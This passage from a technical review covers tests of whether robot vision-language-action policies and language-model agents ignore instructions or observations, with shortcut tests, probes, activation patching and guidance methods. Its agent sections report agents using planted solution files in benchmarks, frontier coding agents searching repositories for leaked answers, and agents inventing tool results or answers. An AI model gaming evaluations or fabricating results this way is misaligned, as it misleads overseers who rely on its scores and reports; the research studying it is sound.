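| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 30.8% | 65.6% |

Removing the instruction hurt π0's performance far more than π0.5's, but when asked for a different object, both policies touched the original one about twice as often as the requested one. How much a policy's performance drops without an instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether it will follow a new one.

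π0.5 succeeded at the requested task in 13.2% of attempts, and OpenVLA-OFT in 0.4%. A policy might fail because it can't perform the new movement, so Fang and colleagues repeated one group of tasks after removing the original object from the scene. The three models' average success rate doubled from 20% to 40%. The original object had been drawing the arm away from tasks it could perform, though the remaining failures must have other causes.

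Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern on a real robot arm. When they requested a different visible object within reach, π0.5 completed the task with the original object in 74.2% of trials and with the requested one in 5.8%. In their simulation tests, two models that learn to predict future video as well as actions went for the original object in more than 96% of trials, so learning to predict video does not by itself solve the problem.

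Fang and colleagues propose counterfactual action guidance (CAG), which computes each action with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

action = action without + ω × (action with − action without).

At ω = 1 the action is unchanged. At 1.5, the setting for π0.5, an instruction that would have shifted the gripper 2 cm to the left shifts it 3 cm. When an empty instruction was used to produce the "without" action, π0.5 touched the requested object in 40.5% of attempts and completed 16.8% of the tasks. These figures rose to 46.3% and 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only policy produced that action instead. On a real arm, CAG with the vision-only policy raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

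CAG takes about 1.6 times as long to compute each batch of actions, or 1.7 times with the separate policy. Too large an ω makes the movements inaccurate. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't give the policy a skill it lacks.

### Measuring the pull of a visual cue

Running a robot through every conflict is slow. The viewpoint test by Gerigk and colleagues, described earlier, swaps the camera views of two tasks, and they also devised a measure that predicts the result without moving the robot. This measure, the action margin, uses the internal state from which the network produces its action:

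1. Average this state over the first images of the training recordings, separately for task A with view A and for task B with view B. These averages are the two reference points.
2. Give the network instruction A with view B and record its state. The "task" reference is now the one for task A, and the "cue" reference is the one for view B.
3. Calculate (distance to the task reference − distance to the cue reference) / distance between the references.

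If the references are 10 units apart and the new state is 9 from the task reference and 3 from the cue reference, the margin is 0.6. A positive margin means the new state is closer to the reference associated with the view, and a negative margin means it is closer to the reference associated with the instruction. The researchers average the margin over both crossed pairings.

The margin ranked 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference in nearly the same order as their shortcut rates did (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it is useful for comparing models before a long evaluation. But the tester must already suspect the cue and be able to cross it with the task. A negative margin also doesn't mean the robot will succeed, since SmolVLA usually failed the crossed tasks without taking the shortcut.

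The choice of base model, the vision-language model on which a VLA is built, made a large difference. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced only SmolVLA's base model, shortcuts generally became more common, especially with PaliGemma, the base model of π0. Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best general benchmark scores of the base models, produced a policy with a low success rate and a high shortcut rate.

Attention is the mechanism by which one token draws information from others. To see where the cue enters, one experiment blocked attention between the action tokens and one input at a time. In the early layers, the image moved the action state towards the cue. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved it back in later layers, but this correction was weak or reversed in models that took the shortcut.

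Their remedy, task scrubbing, uses the adversary from invariance training to make the task hard to identify from the image features. The robot can still get its task from the instruction, but scrubbing may also remove other visual information that helps identify the task, such as the position of an object.

| Model | Crossed views: success before and after | Crossed views: shortcuts before and after | Original views: success before and after |
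|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The average for π0.5 includes one training run out of three in which the policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. π0.5 may have succeeded less often with the original views because it lost useful visual information. On a real two-armed robot, the researchers paired each task with a cup colour and a background. Scrubbing raised success with crossed cues from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for a variant with an older base model.

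All these experiments involved only two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by how well it worked on crossed cues, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. An engineer who doesn't know the cue can't tune the method this way, and the researchers say that setting the strength reliably from ordinary data is still an open problem.

### Decoding the requested object

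If a robot picks up the wrong object, its policy may have lost the information about which one the user requested. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training probes on the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, another VLA. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, even though the two policies went for the original object in 86.5% and 96.5% of simulated trials.

A probe can succeed where the policy fails because the two may use different parts of the representation. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, r for the requested object and s for the scene, and the policy computes its action as 0 × r + 1 × s. A probe that reads r always identifies the requested object, but changing r has no effect on the action.

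This probe's success is also unsurprising. It used the part of the network that processes the words of the instruction, so it only had to find a name that the researchers had typed in. Its success shows that the network had not erased the name, but not that it had connected the name with an object in the image.

Task scrubbing gives further evidence that a policy may not use information that can be decoded from its features. After scrubbing, linear probes could still identify the task from the image features, but π0 had stopped taking the shortcut. A failed probe, as with the falling fruit in *catcher*, suggests instead that the features lack the information.

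Some researchers test whether a policy ignores its instructions by measuring how much of the action tokens' attention goes to each input. By one such measure, the instruction contributed only about 1.7% of the input to π0.5's actions on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. But Jiang and colleagues found that a random sentence cut π0.5's success on the same benchmark from 72.8% to 48.9%, so an input with a small share of attention can have a large effect. Conversely, when Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image until the instruction dominated their measure of influence, π0 still took the viewpoint shortcut in 68% of attempts.

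### Altering the network's internal activity

The standard way to intervene inside a network is activation patching, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7:

1. Run the network with the original instruction and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on the same image with an altered instruction.
3. Repeat the altered run, but replace the activity at one layer with the saved activity.
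4. Measure how far this moves the predicted action back towards the correct one.

A large change shows that the layer carries information that affects the action. Each layer and position requires its own run, so testers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. Wulff and Cangelosi found the estimate reliable for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so a tester should check it against some exact results.

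Both models reacted strongly when the researchers removed the instruction or reversed a direction in it, such as "left". They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that their test shows whether language influences the action, not whether the policy interprets it correctly. A policy that reacts to "right" by moving in a third direction would also show a large effect.

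A patch with no effect is weak evidence that the policy ignores the information. *STAGE* (2026) took the activity produced by a request for a different object and patched it into one layer of OpenVLA, an earlier VLA. On average over 100 examples, the patch did not move the actions closer to those for the new request. The paper calls this a preliminary check and warns that it does not prove the policy ignores the information. The request may reach the action through other layers.

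Patches that do change behaviour also need careful interpretation. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) took the whole internal state that π0.5 passes to its action-producing part and replaced it with the state from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 controls. But the new state contained the other task's image as well as its instruction, and the robot never completed the other task.

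Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activity during one task on a real arm and inserted it during another. The arm performed the recorded task in all 26 attempts, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. When they moved the object 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, although it went to the new position without the inserted activity. They conclude that the policy's movements are tied to fixed coordinates. But they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that produce the action, and reused the recorded random noise from which the model generates its movements. This comes close to replaying the recorded commands, so the arm would probably have missed the moved object even if the policy normally tracked objects well.

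### When the instruction overrides the image

An instruction can also override the scene, when it triggers a familiar movement and the robot ignores where the object now is. Chen and colleagues labelled 381 attempts by π0.5 in altered LIBERO tasks and found that 69% followed a movement from training, sometimes from a different task that the new instruction resembled. The movement was incoherent in only 4% of attempts.

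In these attempts, the robot still used the image to guide its hand, but not to choose its target. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them by 10 cm. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for the wrong object, the one now near the requested object's old position.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues devised a test that separates the two faults. They left a LIBERO scene unchanged but asked the policy for a different object in it. They chose pairs of scene and object for which three locations differed: where the arm goes in the scene's original task, where the requested object stood in training, and where it stands in the test scene. They then recorded where the gripper first closed.

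| Model | Place of the scene's original task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 79% | 1% |

The first three models mostly take a scene shortcut, while the π models mostly take an instruction shortcut. None of the six reaches the requested object more than 1% of the time. SmolVLA avoided the viewpoint shortcut in Gerigk and colleagues' test but usually takes the scene shortcut here, so a policy that avoids one visual shortcut may still take another.

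The result also makes it harder to interpret Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually goes to the original object. In this set of LIBERO tasks, the object to be picked up always starts in one of two places. An arm that goes to the original object may therefore be following the scene, or going to where the newly requested object stood in training. A conflict test can distinguish these shortcuts only if they lead to different places.

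Zhang and colleagues then moved the requested object and kept the instruction the same. In π0.5, the tokens for the object's name directed their attention to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction can affect the action by two routes in this network:

- On the **grounding pathway**, image tokens read the instruction, and action tokens then read the image tokens. This route can connect the name with the object's current position.
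- On the **direct pathway**, action tokens read the instruction themselves, without going through the image.

Masking the attention between the relevant tokens blocked each pathway in turn. Blocking the grounding pathway reduced the number of times the arm reached the moved object from 29 in 200 attempts to 0, while blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64. So the policy was already using the object's new position, but the direct pathway often overrode that information. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct pathway blocked, because both pathways led to the same place.

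CAG can backfire because it amplifies the total effect of the instruction, including the part that pulls the arm to the wrong place. Suppose the moved object is on the left, the grounding pathway pushes the arm left by 2 units, and the direct pathway pushes it right by 5. If the effects add up, the arm moves 3 units right. Multiplying the total by 1.5 moves it 4.5 units right, further from the object. Across three groups of tasks with moved objects, CAG reduced the average rate at which π0.5 reached the object from 62.6% to 61.1%. When the object was a can of soup, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 attempts without CAG and 5 of 50 with it.

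Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, pathway-separated guidance (PSG), which adjusts each pathway separately. It measures each pathway's effect by blocking that pathway, then subtracts the direct effect and adds five times the grounding effect. In the example, the arm would move −3 + 5 + 10 = 12 units left. The table gives average success rates for π0.5.

| Tasks | No guidance | CAG | PSG |
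|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| Moved objects, same instruction | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Same scene, new request | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |

PSG requires no training, but it works only if the policy can already connect an object's name with the object. It did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right part of the image. In π0, blocking either pathway produced no reaches that clearly depended on seeing the moved object, so there may be nothing useful to amplify. The researchers chose the two strengths using some of the starting positions on which they later tested the method, so the results may slightly overstate how well it works.

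Chen and colleagues address the instruction shortcut during training by pairing demonstrations that have the same instruction but need different movements because the objects are in different places. The instruction alone then no longer determines the movement. With 400 demonstrations on a real arm, the policy succeeded at new positions in 3 of 40 trials when every demonstration used the same layout, and in 30 of 40 when they used four. Training on both members of a pair in the same step raised this to 35.

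The policy must also be able to distinguish the paired scenes. An early simulated version mirrored each scene front to back, which left the main objects in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, fixed the problem.

A policy with a scene shortcut lacks training data that pair the same scene with different instructions, and one with an instruction shortcut lacks data that pair the same instruction with different scenes. Before collecting either kind, a tester can use the following outcomes to narrow down the fault.

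| Test outcome | Diagnosis it supports |
|---|---|
| A policy trained without instructions scores almost as well | The benchmark rarely requires reading |
| An empty instruction lowers the score, but wrong object names hardly do | The policy needs an instruction but makes little use of the names |
| After a new request, the arm goes to the scene's usual target | Scene shortcut |
| After a new request, the arm goes to where the named object stood in training | Instruction shortcut |
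| A probe finds the requested object, but the arm ignores the request | Unused information |
| Good probes can't find the factor | Probably missing information |
| Blocking one pathway makes the arm more accurate | The policy uses the right information, but another pathway overrides it |

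## Testing whether a language-model agent ignores what it observes

A language-model agent works entirely through text. It receives a task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a call format. The model writes a call, such as a web search or a terminal command. A program runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes its next call.

The needed factors are the task, what each tool does and what the results contain. A formatting tag in the prompt is a nuisance factor, and so is a tool's name if the description explains the tool. Unexpected content in a result can be a needed factor or a nuisance factor.

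Both imitation and reinforcement learning can tie the agent's behaviour to the wrong factor. Many agents learn by imitating recorded runs, usually successful ones by a stronger model. If a tool is named "go to" in every run, the agent can match the data by relying on either the tool's name or its description. The results of actions in these runs also nearly always fit the plan, so the agent has little need to read them closely. In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces any habit that accompanies correct answers, even a useless one.

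The kinds of test used on robot policies also work on language-model agents, and the tester only has to edit text. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced a shopping agent's task with "xxxx". In one example, the agent noted that the goal was missing, guessed from its own earlier click that the user wanted grey curtains, and bought them. As in policy confounding, the agent used its own behaviour as a substitute for the information it needed.

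### Renaming the tools

Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether agents trained on recorded runs had learned the tasks or only the interface (*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, February 2026). They renamed the actions in 16 simulated environments, so the old names no longer worked, but kept the tasks and the actions' effects and descriptions the same. One version used synonyms, such as "navigate to" for "go to", and another used meaningless codes, such as "z1".

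The clearest evidence compares the same model before and after training. These are the scores out of 100 for Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model:

| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | Before | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| Science experiments | After | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| Household chores | Before | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| Household chores | After | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
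| Online shopping | Before | 16.0 | 15.6 | 10.9 |
| Online shopping | After | 86.5 | 78.0 | 76.8 |

Renaming made little difference to the untrained model in most cases, so the new names did not make the tasks much harder. In the science environment, training raised the score by 46 points with the original names but by only 21 with either set of new ones, so more than half of the gain depended on the names. In the household environment, the trained model did worse than the untrained one when codes replaced the action names. In the shopping environment, most of the gain remained with the new names, so training on recorded runs does not always teach the interface at the expense of the task.

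Trained agents often kept using the old names after these were replaced with synonyms. In the science environment, a smaller Gemma model used the old names 13.2 times per task after training, compared with 0.15 times before. In one shopping run, an agent wrote "click", received an instruction to use "press" instead, and wrote "click" again.

Gu and colleagues also made both names available at once and measured which one the agent preferred. For each task they calculated (uses of the old name + 1) / (uses of the new name + 1), and took the geometric mean over tasks. In the science environment, the smaller Gemma model's mean rose from 0.88 before training to 7.69 after.

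The preference value does not explain the largest drop in the study. On a different version of the shopping environment, AgentLM-13B fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with codes. Its preference value was 1.00 when both names were available. This could mean that it did not favor the old names, but an agent that makes no calls also scores 1, as does one that always picks whichever name comes first, because the measure averages over both orders. The codes may also have caused some other difficulty, since GPT-5 mini, which was not trained on these runs, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with them. There are no scores for AgentLM's base model in this environment, so the before-and-after comparisons are better evidence.

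Gu and colleagues suggest that agents rely more on names when they must learn many tools from limited data. Scores dropped much less in a crafting game with three actions than in the science environment, which has 26. The score with the original names can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. On database tasks, early training of another model raised that score but lowered the score with new names. The gap narrowed later, but in the science environment it persisted through all eight passes over the data.

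Reinforcement learning helps with some of these problems. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model by imitation and by reinforcement. When a tool call returned a notice that the tool was obsolete and the name of a replacement, the imitation-trained agent tended to treat the notice as a success and invent the results it had expected, while the reinforcement-trained agent switched tools. After a fatal error with no alternative tool, the reinforcement-trained agent typically acknowledged the failure but still made up an answer.

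The imitation data contained no refusals. The model refused impossible tasks of this kind 12.2% of the time before imitation training and 0.2% afterwards. When Lv and colleagues added runs that ended in a refusal, the rate rose to 99.2%, which is good evidence that the lack of refusals in the data caused the model's failure to refuse.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can still depend on the tool interface they were trained with. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on household tasks with 13 tools, then tested them with the tools merged into five that had the same functions. An agent given only one-line tool descriptions wrote 81.2% of its calls in an invalid format, and its success rate fell by 47.8 percentage points. Another agent, given fuller descriptions, a list of the tools available at each step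 and a note of what it was carrying, wrote only 4.3% of its calls in an invalid format, and its success rate fell by 17.3 points. Each agent had the same kind of help in the test as in training. An agent with the list of available tools but short descriptions still wrote 75.1% of its calls in an invalid format, so the list alone was not enough.

### Tool calls triggered by a cue

An agent can also respond to something it should ignore. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. In each training run, they added a cue to all the questions of one kind. For example, every factual question might begin with a made-up web-index number, which has nothing to do with whether the question needs a search. The agent's reward depended only on its final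 answer, so a needless search did not lower the reward if the answer was correct.

They then ran a counterfactual test, giving the agent the same mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the agent had not trained on.

| Training | Searches without the web-index cue | Searches with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
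|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| Without the cue | 0.1% | 1.5% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| With the cue on factual questions | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| With the cue and a penalty for needless calls | 0.2% | 0.2% | 88.8% | 92.8% |

The cue raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points in the third row but by 1.4 in the second, so the agent had learned the link in training. Accuracy fell by just 1.4 points, so an engineer who measured only accuracy would probably have missed the problem. On harder mathematics problems, the same cue raised the search rate by 19.9 points.

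Adding code-like cues to the mathematics problems during training did not produce a similar rise in needless Python calls. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a cue becomes linked to a tool only once the agent has learned to use the tool well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed.

A control experiment swapped the cues between tasks to check whether their meaning mattered. Code-like cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search-like cues on mathematics problems had no clear effect on Python calls. So the agent's competence and a cue that suggests the tool both seem to matter. But the evidence for competence comes from only two kinds of task, which differ in many other ways. A better test would continue the mathematics training until the agent improved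 and check whether the code-like cues began to work.

The strength of the correlation mattered too. With a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, the search rate on the harder problems rose by 21.7 points when all training questions with the cue were factual, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. If half of all questions carry the cue and half are factual, the mutual information between the cue and the question type is 0.28 bits at 80% and 0.12 bits at 70%. Treating anything below 80% as safe would be risky, because each result comes from one training run of a single 7-billion-parameter model.

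For the penalty in the table's last row, a second language model sees the question and the proposed call and judges whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. A correct answer adds 1 to the reward, and each needless call subtracts 0.5. Yang and colleagues call this a tool-necessity reward, although necessary calls add nothing to it. The penalty reduced needless searches to between 0% and 0.3% for all three search-like cues, and accuracy was no lower than after training without the cue.

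These results cover only mathematics problems, where never searching is a good policy. They don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it. The method also depends on the judge, which could itself mistake a cue for a real need to search.

An agent that wrongly decides whether to call a tool may still represent whether it needs the tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a linear probe could reliably predict this need from agents' internal states, even when the agents did not act on it. The same probe could show whether an agent trained on data with a spurious cue has lost this information or still has it but doesn't use it.

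### Solutions left in plain view

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested what agents do with useful information they did not expect. They placed complete solutions in three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks; SWE-Bench Verified, in which agents fix problems in real software; and AppWorld, in which they manage simulated apps such as email and calendars. In the first two, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

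The researchers counted a solution as found if it appeared in the agent's text, and as used if the agent referred to it in a command, even just to read it. They tested the open models gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A that they had trained on terminal tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Found | Used | Used, as a share of runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
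| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

The fourth column gives the headline figures as shares of all runs: 37–50% on Terminal-Bench and under 7% on AppWorld. On SWE-Bench Verified, the models used the solution in 6% to 17% of all runs. The last column better measures whether agents ignored what they had seen. By that measure, the AppWorld result is much more striking than the Terminal-Bench result, where two of the three models used the solution in most of the runs that found it.

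On SWE-Bench, agents given a dedicated file-editing tool succeeded more often but were less likely to use a solution they had found. For gpt-oss-120b in one setup, success rose from 46.9% to 50.9%, while use of found solutions fell from 17.4% to 11.3%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing out of habit instead of first examining their surroundings.

### Blindness or restraint

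An agent that sees a solution but does not use it may have overlooked its importance, or may have decided that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues favour the first explanation. They used a language model to review what the agents wrote in the three turns after seeing a solution, and found no case in which an agent rejected it as a trap and at most 4.9% in which the agent preferred its own approach. In AppWorld, GLM-4.7 almost never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in about half the runs where it left the solution unused, so in some of these runs the agent registered the file but did not use the information.

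Written reasoning is incomplete evidence, because a model can decline a shortcut without giving a reason. The prompt also told agents to complete the task "all by yourself". The rest of that sentence is about not asking the user for help, but an agent might reasonably infer that it should not use a ready-made answer.

On Terminal-Bench, however, the prompt told agents to investigate every file they found before starting, so an agent that left the solution unopened failed to follow instructions, even if it did so to avoid cheating. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from lowest to highest also increased how often it used a solution it had found, from 18% to 46%.

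When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to look for the solution file and run it, the agent used the file in 95% of runs. It was therefore able to use the file, but the instruction also gave it permission, so the result doesn't show whether it had otherwise overlooked the file or held back from using it. In a more useful test, the researchers asked the agent, when it first saw the file, to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This raised use from 37.1% to 53.3% of runs without explicitly permitting the shortcut, so inattention probably explains part of the gap on Terminal-Bench. The researchers ran no equivalent test on AppWorld, where the gap is largest and the prompt did not tell agents to investigate everything.

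More recent coding agents can behave very differently. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reports that nearly every frontier model tested searched the project's history and the file system for leaked answers, mostly on the hardest problems, even though the environment contained none. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments where answers did leak. The April test would give such an agent a high score for curiosity, although many developers would consider its behaviour a fault.

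A fairer test uses information that the agent is clearly allowed to act on, such as a notice that a tool has changed. Gu et al. and Lv et al. found that agents trained on recorded runs often fail this test too. A test can also use faults in tool results. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents missed 41% of faults that came without an error message, and that they detected these faults at a rate 32 percentage points lower than faults that came with one.

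Agents can also trust tool results too much, so they don't ignore results in general. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but false tool results. When the false information came from a web search, the models adopted it 68.0% of the time on average. Some questioned a result in their reasoning and even stated the correct answer. This fits Engländer and colleagues' view that agents use their surroundings to fetch the information they expect, but seldom to revise their plans.

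### What the training data contributed

Engländer and colleagues trained versions of Command A on three sets of tasks to see whether narrow training data make agents less curious. They regard AppWorld's tasks as a narrow subset of the kinds in Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Found | Used | Used, as a share of runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
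| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | 65.2% | 40.8% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Software repair | 72.9% | 47.5% | 65% |
| AppWorld | Terminal | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |
| AppWorld | AppWorld | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 93.0% | 21.5% | 23% |

The AppWorld results support the paper's conclusion that narrow training reduces curiosity. The agent trained on AppWorld found the solution more often than the terminal-trained agent but used it less. It completed more tasks on a single attempt, but slightly fewer when each agent had ten attempts.

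The other results are less consistent with this conclusion. On Terminal-Bench, the AppWorld-trained agent used fewer solutions only because it found fewer, and it was just as likely to use the ones it found. On SWE-Bench, the agent trained on software repair used more solutions than the terminal-trained one, though these figures come from a single training run per agent. The experiments also lack use rates for Command A before this training, so they compare training sets but don't show whether training reduced curiosity.

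How the researchers chose the recordings may also have had an effect. For each task, they generated five runs with gpt-oss-120b and kept only the shortest successful one. This removes runs with detours, including any in which the agent stopped to examine something unexpected. They used this rule for all three training sets, so comparing the sets can't reveal its effect.

Engländer and colleagues also tried three changes to the training data: choosing runs with a more exploratory first step, removing files partway through a run and later restoring them, and inserting misleading steps that the agent had to recover from. None of these made agents more likely to use the solutions. The refusal examples in Lv and colleagues' experiment worked very well, but they taught one specific response to an explicit error. Teaching an agent to notice useful information that nothing marks as important may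 be much harder.

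## Measuring the cost in training data and performance

When an agent fails a test, the reason it failed determines whether an engineer should collect more data or change the representation. Irrelevant variation, such as moving advertisements behind a pedestrian signal, slows learning, but more data can make up for it. Missing information lowers the best performance the agent can reach, however much data the engineer collects.

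### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training data. Suppose two delivery robots learn to cross a street where a police officer overrules the signal 10% of the time. Robot A's representation leaves out the officer, so its error rate can't fall below 10%. Robot B's representation includes the signal, the officer, and every passing advertisement, so the robot needs many examples to learn which parts matter. For illustration, let A's error rate after n recorded crossings be 10% + 100%/√n, and let B's be 500%/√n.

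| Recorded crossings | Errors by A, blind to the officer | Errors by B, distracted by advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 25% |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1% | 0.5% |

An engineer with 400 recordings would choose the robot that is blind to the officer, but one with 10,000 would choose the other robot. Comparing the robots at a single dataset size can't distinguish slow learning from a limit on performance, so the engineer needs a separate training run at each of several sizes. If performance keeps improving whenever the data double, learning is probably just slow. If it has stopped improving, there is probably a limit, although a slow curve can look flat over a short range. Both problems can occur together, as they did for agents with the inverse encoder in *catcher*.

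A curve can be flat even if the representation has lost nothing. The network may be too small, or the recordings may contain a spurious correlation, such as the one between rain and red signals, and adding more recordings of the same kind only repeats it.

Many papers instead plot performance against training steps on a fixed dataset. That curve can flatten simply because the agent has learned all it can from those recordings, so it is weak evidence about the effect of adding more data.

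### A comparison that separates the costs

To measure what one factor costs, an engineer can train on the same task, with the same number of recordings, in three conditions:

- **Clean:** the factor keeps one value throughout.
- **Varied:** the factor varies as it will in use.
- **Removed:** the factor varies, but masking or invariance training keeps it out of the representation.

The engineer tests the clean policy in clean scenes and the other two policies in varied scenes, then repeats the experiment with less training data and with more.

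| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Varied learns more slowly than clean but reaches the same level | The variation costs data |
| Removed learns faster than varied and ends at least as high | The policy can ignore the factor in the situations tested |
| Removed levels off below varied | The task needs the factor, or removing it damaged something else |

If the task requires the factor, holding it constant makes the task easier. A robot that meets only green signals has little to learn, so the gap between the clean and varied conditions overstates the effect of distraction. Comparing the varied and removed conditions is more useful. In the earlier example, hiding the signal's colour would limit accuracy to 60%, however much training data the robot had.

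The engineer should also run the comparison with the encoder frozen and then trainable. If performance levels off with the frozen encoder and is better with the trainable one on the same data, the frozen encoder has probably discarded useful information. The improvement could also come from having more parameters to train, so probing the frozen encoder's output for the suspected factor is a sensible further check.

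### Recognition regret and decision regret

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this use of a frozen encoder into a measurement. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return an agent actually gets. They split it into two parts:

- **Recognition regret** is the best return of any agent minus the best return possible with this encoder.
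- **Decision regret** is the best return possible with this encoder minus the agent's actual return.

In practice, the method is useful when an agent does well in training but badly in a new environment. Suppose the agent scores 40 in the new environment, 70 after retraining there only the part that chooses actions, with the encoder frozen, and 100 after retraining the whole agent there. The decision regret is 30 (70 − 40), and the recognition regret is also 30 (100 − 70). If the partial retraining goes badly, the recognition regret will overstate how much of the shortfall comes from the encoder.

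Hüyük and colleagues call a representation under-specific if it has too few features for the task, which produces recognition regret. An over-specific representation has the features the task needs but also irrelevant ones, which can produce decision regret by leading the policy to treat equivalent situations differently.

They demonstrated both in small simulated mazes, where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door at the north, centre or south of a wall. In training, the north door and its key were always red, the centre ones green and the south ones blue. In the test, all the doors and keys were grey. One agent received the whole image. For another, the researchers added false doors of the same colour, so only the colour revealed which position held the real door. A third received images with the colours already changed to grey.

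They ran a similar experiment in the video game Pong, with a progress bar on the screen that counted frames. During training, the game always unfolded the same way, so an agent could play it from the counter alone. The test changed the starting position. The table gives regret on a scale where 1 is the maximum. No agent's regret in training was above 0.07.

| Agent | Total regret in the test | Recognition | Decision |
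|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, whole image | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Maze, colour as the only clue | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Maze, colours hidden | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pong, whole screen | 0.655 | 0.003 | 0.652 |
| Pong, counter only | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.217 |
| Pong, counter hidden | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

In the fourth row, the agent clearly failed to use information it had. Retraining the decision part removed nearly all the regret, so the encoder had kept almost everything the agent needed to play. Hiding the counter also removed the regret, so the agent must have been relying on the counter even though it could see the ball. High decision regret can therefore come from a shortcut as well as from harmless clutter.

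The split for the first maze agent is less certain because it varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of the agent's recognition regret was 0.388, which is larger than the average.

Hüyük and colleagues tried to make the first maze agent's representation less specific by reducing it from 64 channels. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose and total regret did not improve. With fewer channels, the encoder kept the colour of the door and lost its position. The rise in recognition regret was slight until they reached 16 channels, so a moderate reduction did little harm.

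### Measured costs of moving backgrounds

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues tested *RePo* on simulated bodies with natural videos playing behind them. The method trains a representation to predict rewards and penalises the difference between what the model predicts before it receives the next image and what it infers afterwards. Background video is hard to predict, so leaving it out lowers the penalty, but the representation can keep unpredictable information that helps to predict the reward. On six tasks, RePo learned faster than earlier methods and reached higher final returns.

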